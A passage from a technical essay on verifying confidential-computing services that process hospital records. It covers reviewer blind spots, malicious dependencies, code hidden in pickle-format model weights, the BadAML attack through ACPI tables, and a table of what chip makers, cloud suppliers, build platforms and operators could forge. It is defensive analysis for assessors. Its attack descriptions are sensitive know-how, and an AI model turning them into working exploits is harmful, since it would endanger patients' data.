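1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18% in a day

1 − 0.999^6000 ≈ 99.8% in 30 days

If one of a small service's four servers were bad, it would receive a quarter of all records. Adding servers at other companies would not solve this, because records could leak from any company that handles them in readable form.

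### Accurate evidence about bad code

All these replies are meant to make the report true, but the software a true report identifies can still be harmful. *Kettle* trusts source repositories and package registries only to identify code. Its evidence proves which commit and packages went into a build, not that they are free of backdoors.

The firmware of AMD's secure processor shows that reviewers can miss flaws. AMD and Google audited it before the first release of SEV-SNP and found several vulnerabilities. After AMD published part of the source in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, including typing errors and missing input checks, as Shen and Qin recount. Publishing the source helped, but the code had already been running on customers' servers, and finding the flaws took an outsider with the skill and patience to read it.

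A malicious dependency can pass every check too. If the service had built its server with one of the TanStack packages that attackers altered in 2026, its provenance could have listed that package accurately. Once somebody discovers the attack, the service can search the provenance of its releases for the package's digest, and the hospital can work out which days its records were at risk. This works only if the provenance lists every dependency, which SLSA does not require.

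It is harder to establish how much review a published image receives. The flaw in Apple's servers, CVE-2026-20685, shows that outsiders do examine the images. But reported flaws are a poor measure of how much review takes place, because people who find nothing rarely publish. For most of the projects Wilde and colleagues studied, outsiders could not even connect a review to the running software.

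An assessor should ask for the source code reviews. A useful record names the reviewer, the commit, the files they read, the date, what they found and who paid them. The assessor can treat any file missing from these records as unread. A service that releases weekly produces 52 versions a year, so an annual audit covers only one of them. Somebody also has to read the changes between versions, including changes in the packages it depends on.

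Some code is not reviewed because it is not in the image. Build records do not cover code that the server compiles while it runs, which Trail of Bits says is common in machine-learning software. They also do not cover settings that staff change remotely. Model weights can contain code too. Trail of Bits has demonstrated attacks through pickle, a widely used Python format whose files can run code when a program loads them. If the service keeps its weights private, the hospital should require a format that can hold only numbers and labels.

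The host can also supply code through the ACPI tables, which describe a server's devices to the operating system and may include small programs that the VM's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML used such programs to reach a confidential VM's private memory. According to the Ritual engineer, Google's cloud passes these tables to the VM without measuring them. Reviewers should check that the VM either measures the tables or restricts what their programs can do.

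### What each party could forge

An assessor can fill in the table below with the names of real companies. If one company appears in several rows, the assessor should assume that it can do everything in those rows at once and will not reveal its own misconduct. Apple, for example, appears in every row for its original PCC servers.

| Party | What it could forge or falsify alone | What would expose it | What reduces the reliance |
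|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A report with any measurement and session key, though it still needs someone to divert the hospital's traffic | A chip that is missing from the service's published list, or conflicting evidence from a second vendor | Evidence from two independent vendors; a logged list of accepted processors |
| Cloud firmware supplier | False records of the kernel and everything that starts after the firmware; code passed to the VM in unmeasured tables | A rebuild of the firmware, if its source is public; otherwise only an unexplained change in M | A rented whole server with reproducible firmware; a VM that measures or restricts the host's tables |
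| Build platform | Valid provenance that names the reviewed commit for an image built from other source | An independent rebuild with a different result | Signatures from at least two rebuilders, or an attested build with an inner sandbox |
| Source maintainer | Nothing needs forging: a backdoor in the source gets accurate evidence at every later step | A reviewer who reads the change | Approval of every change by a second person; a client that accepts only reviewed commits |
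| Log operator | A separate version of the log that hides entries from monitors; it cannot forge the service's signature on a release | Two people comparing their signed tree heads | Signatures from independent witnesses, such as four of five |
| Service operator | A malicious release with a genuine log entry, a return to an old flawed release, or a web page that skips the checks; with physical access to a server, also a false report | Monitors that inspect every new entry; verification records from customers' clients | A reviewed local client with a short list of approved digests; servers in a building that another company guards |
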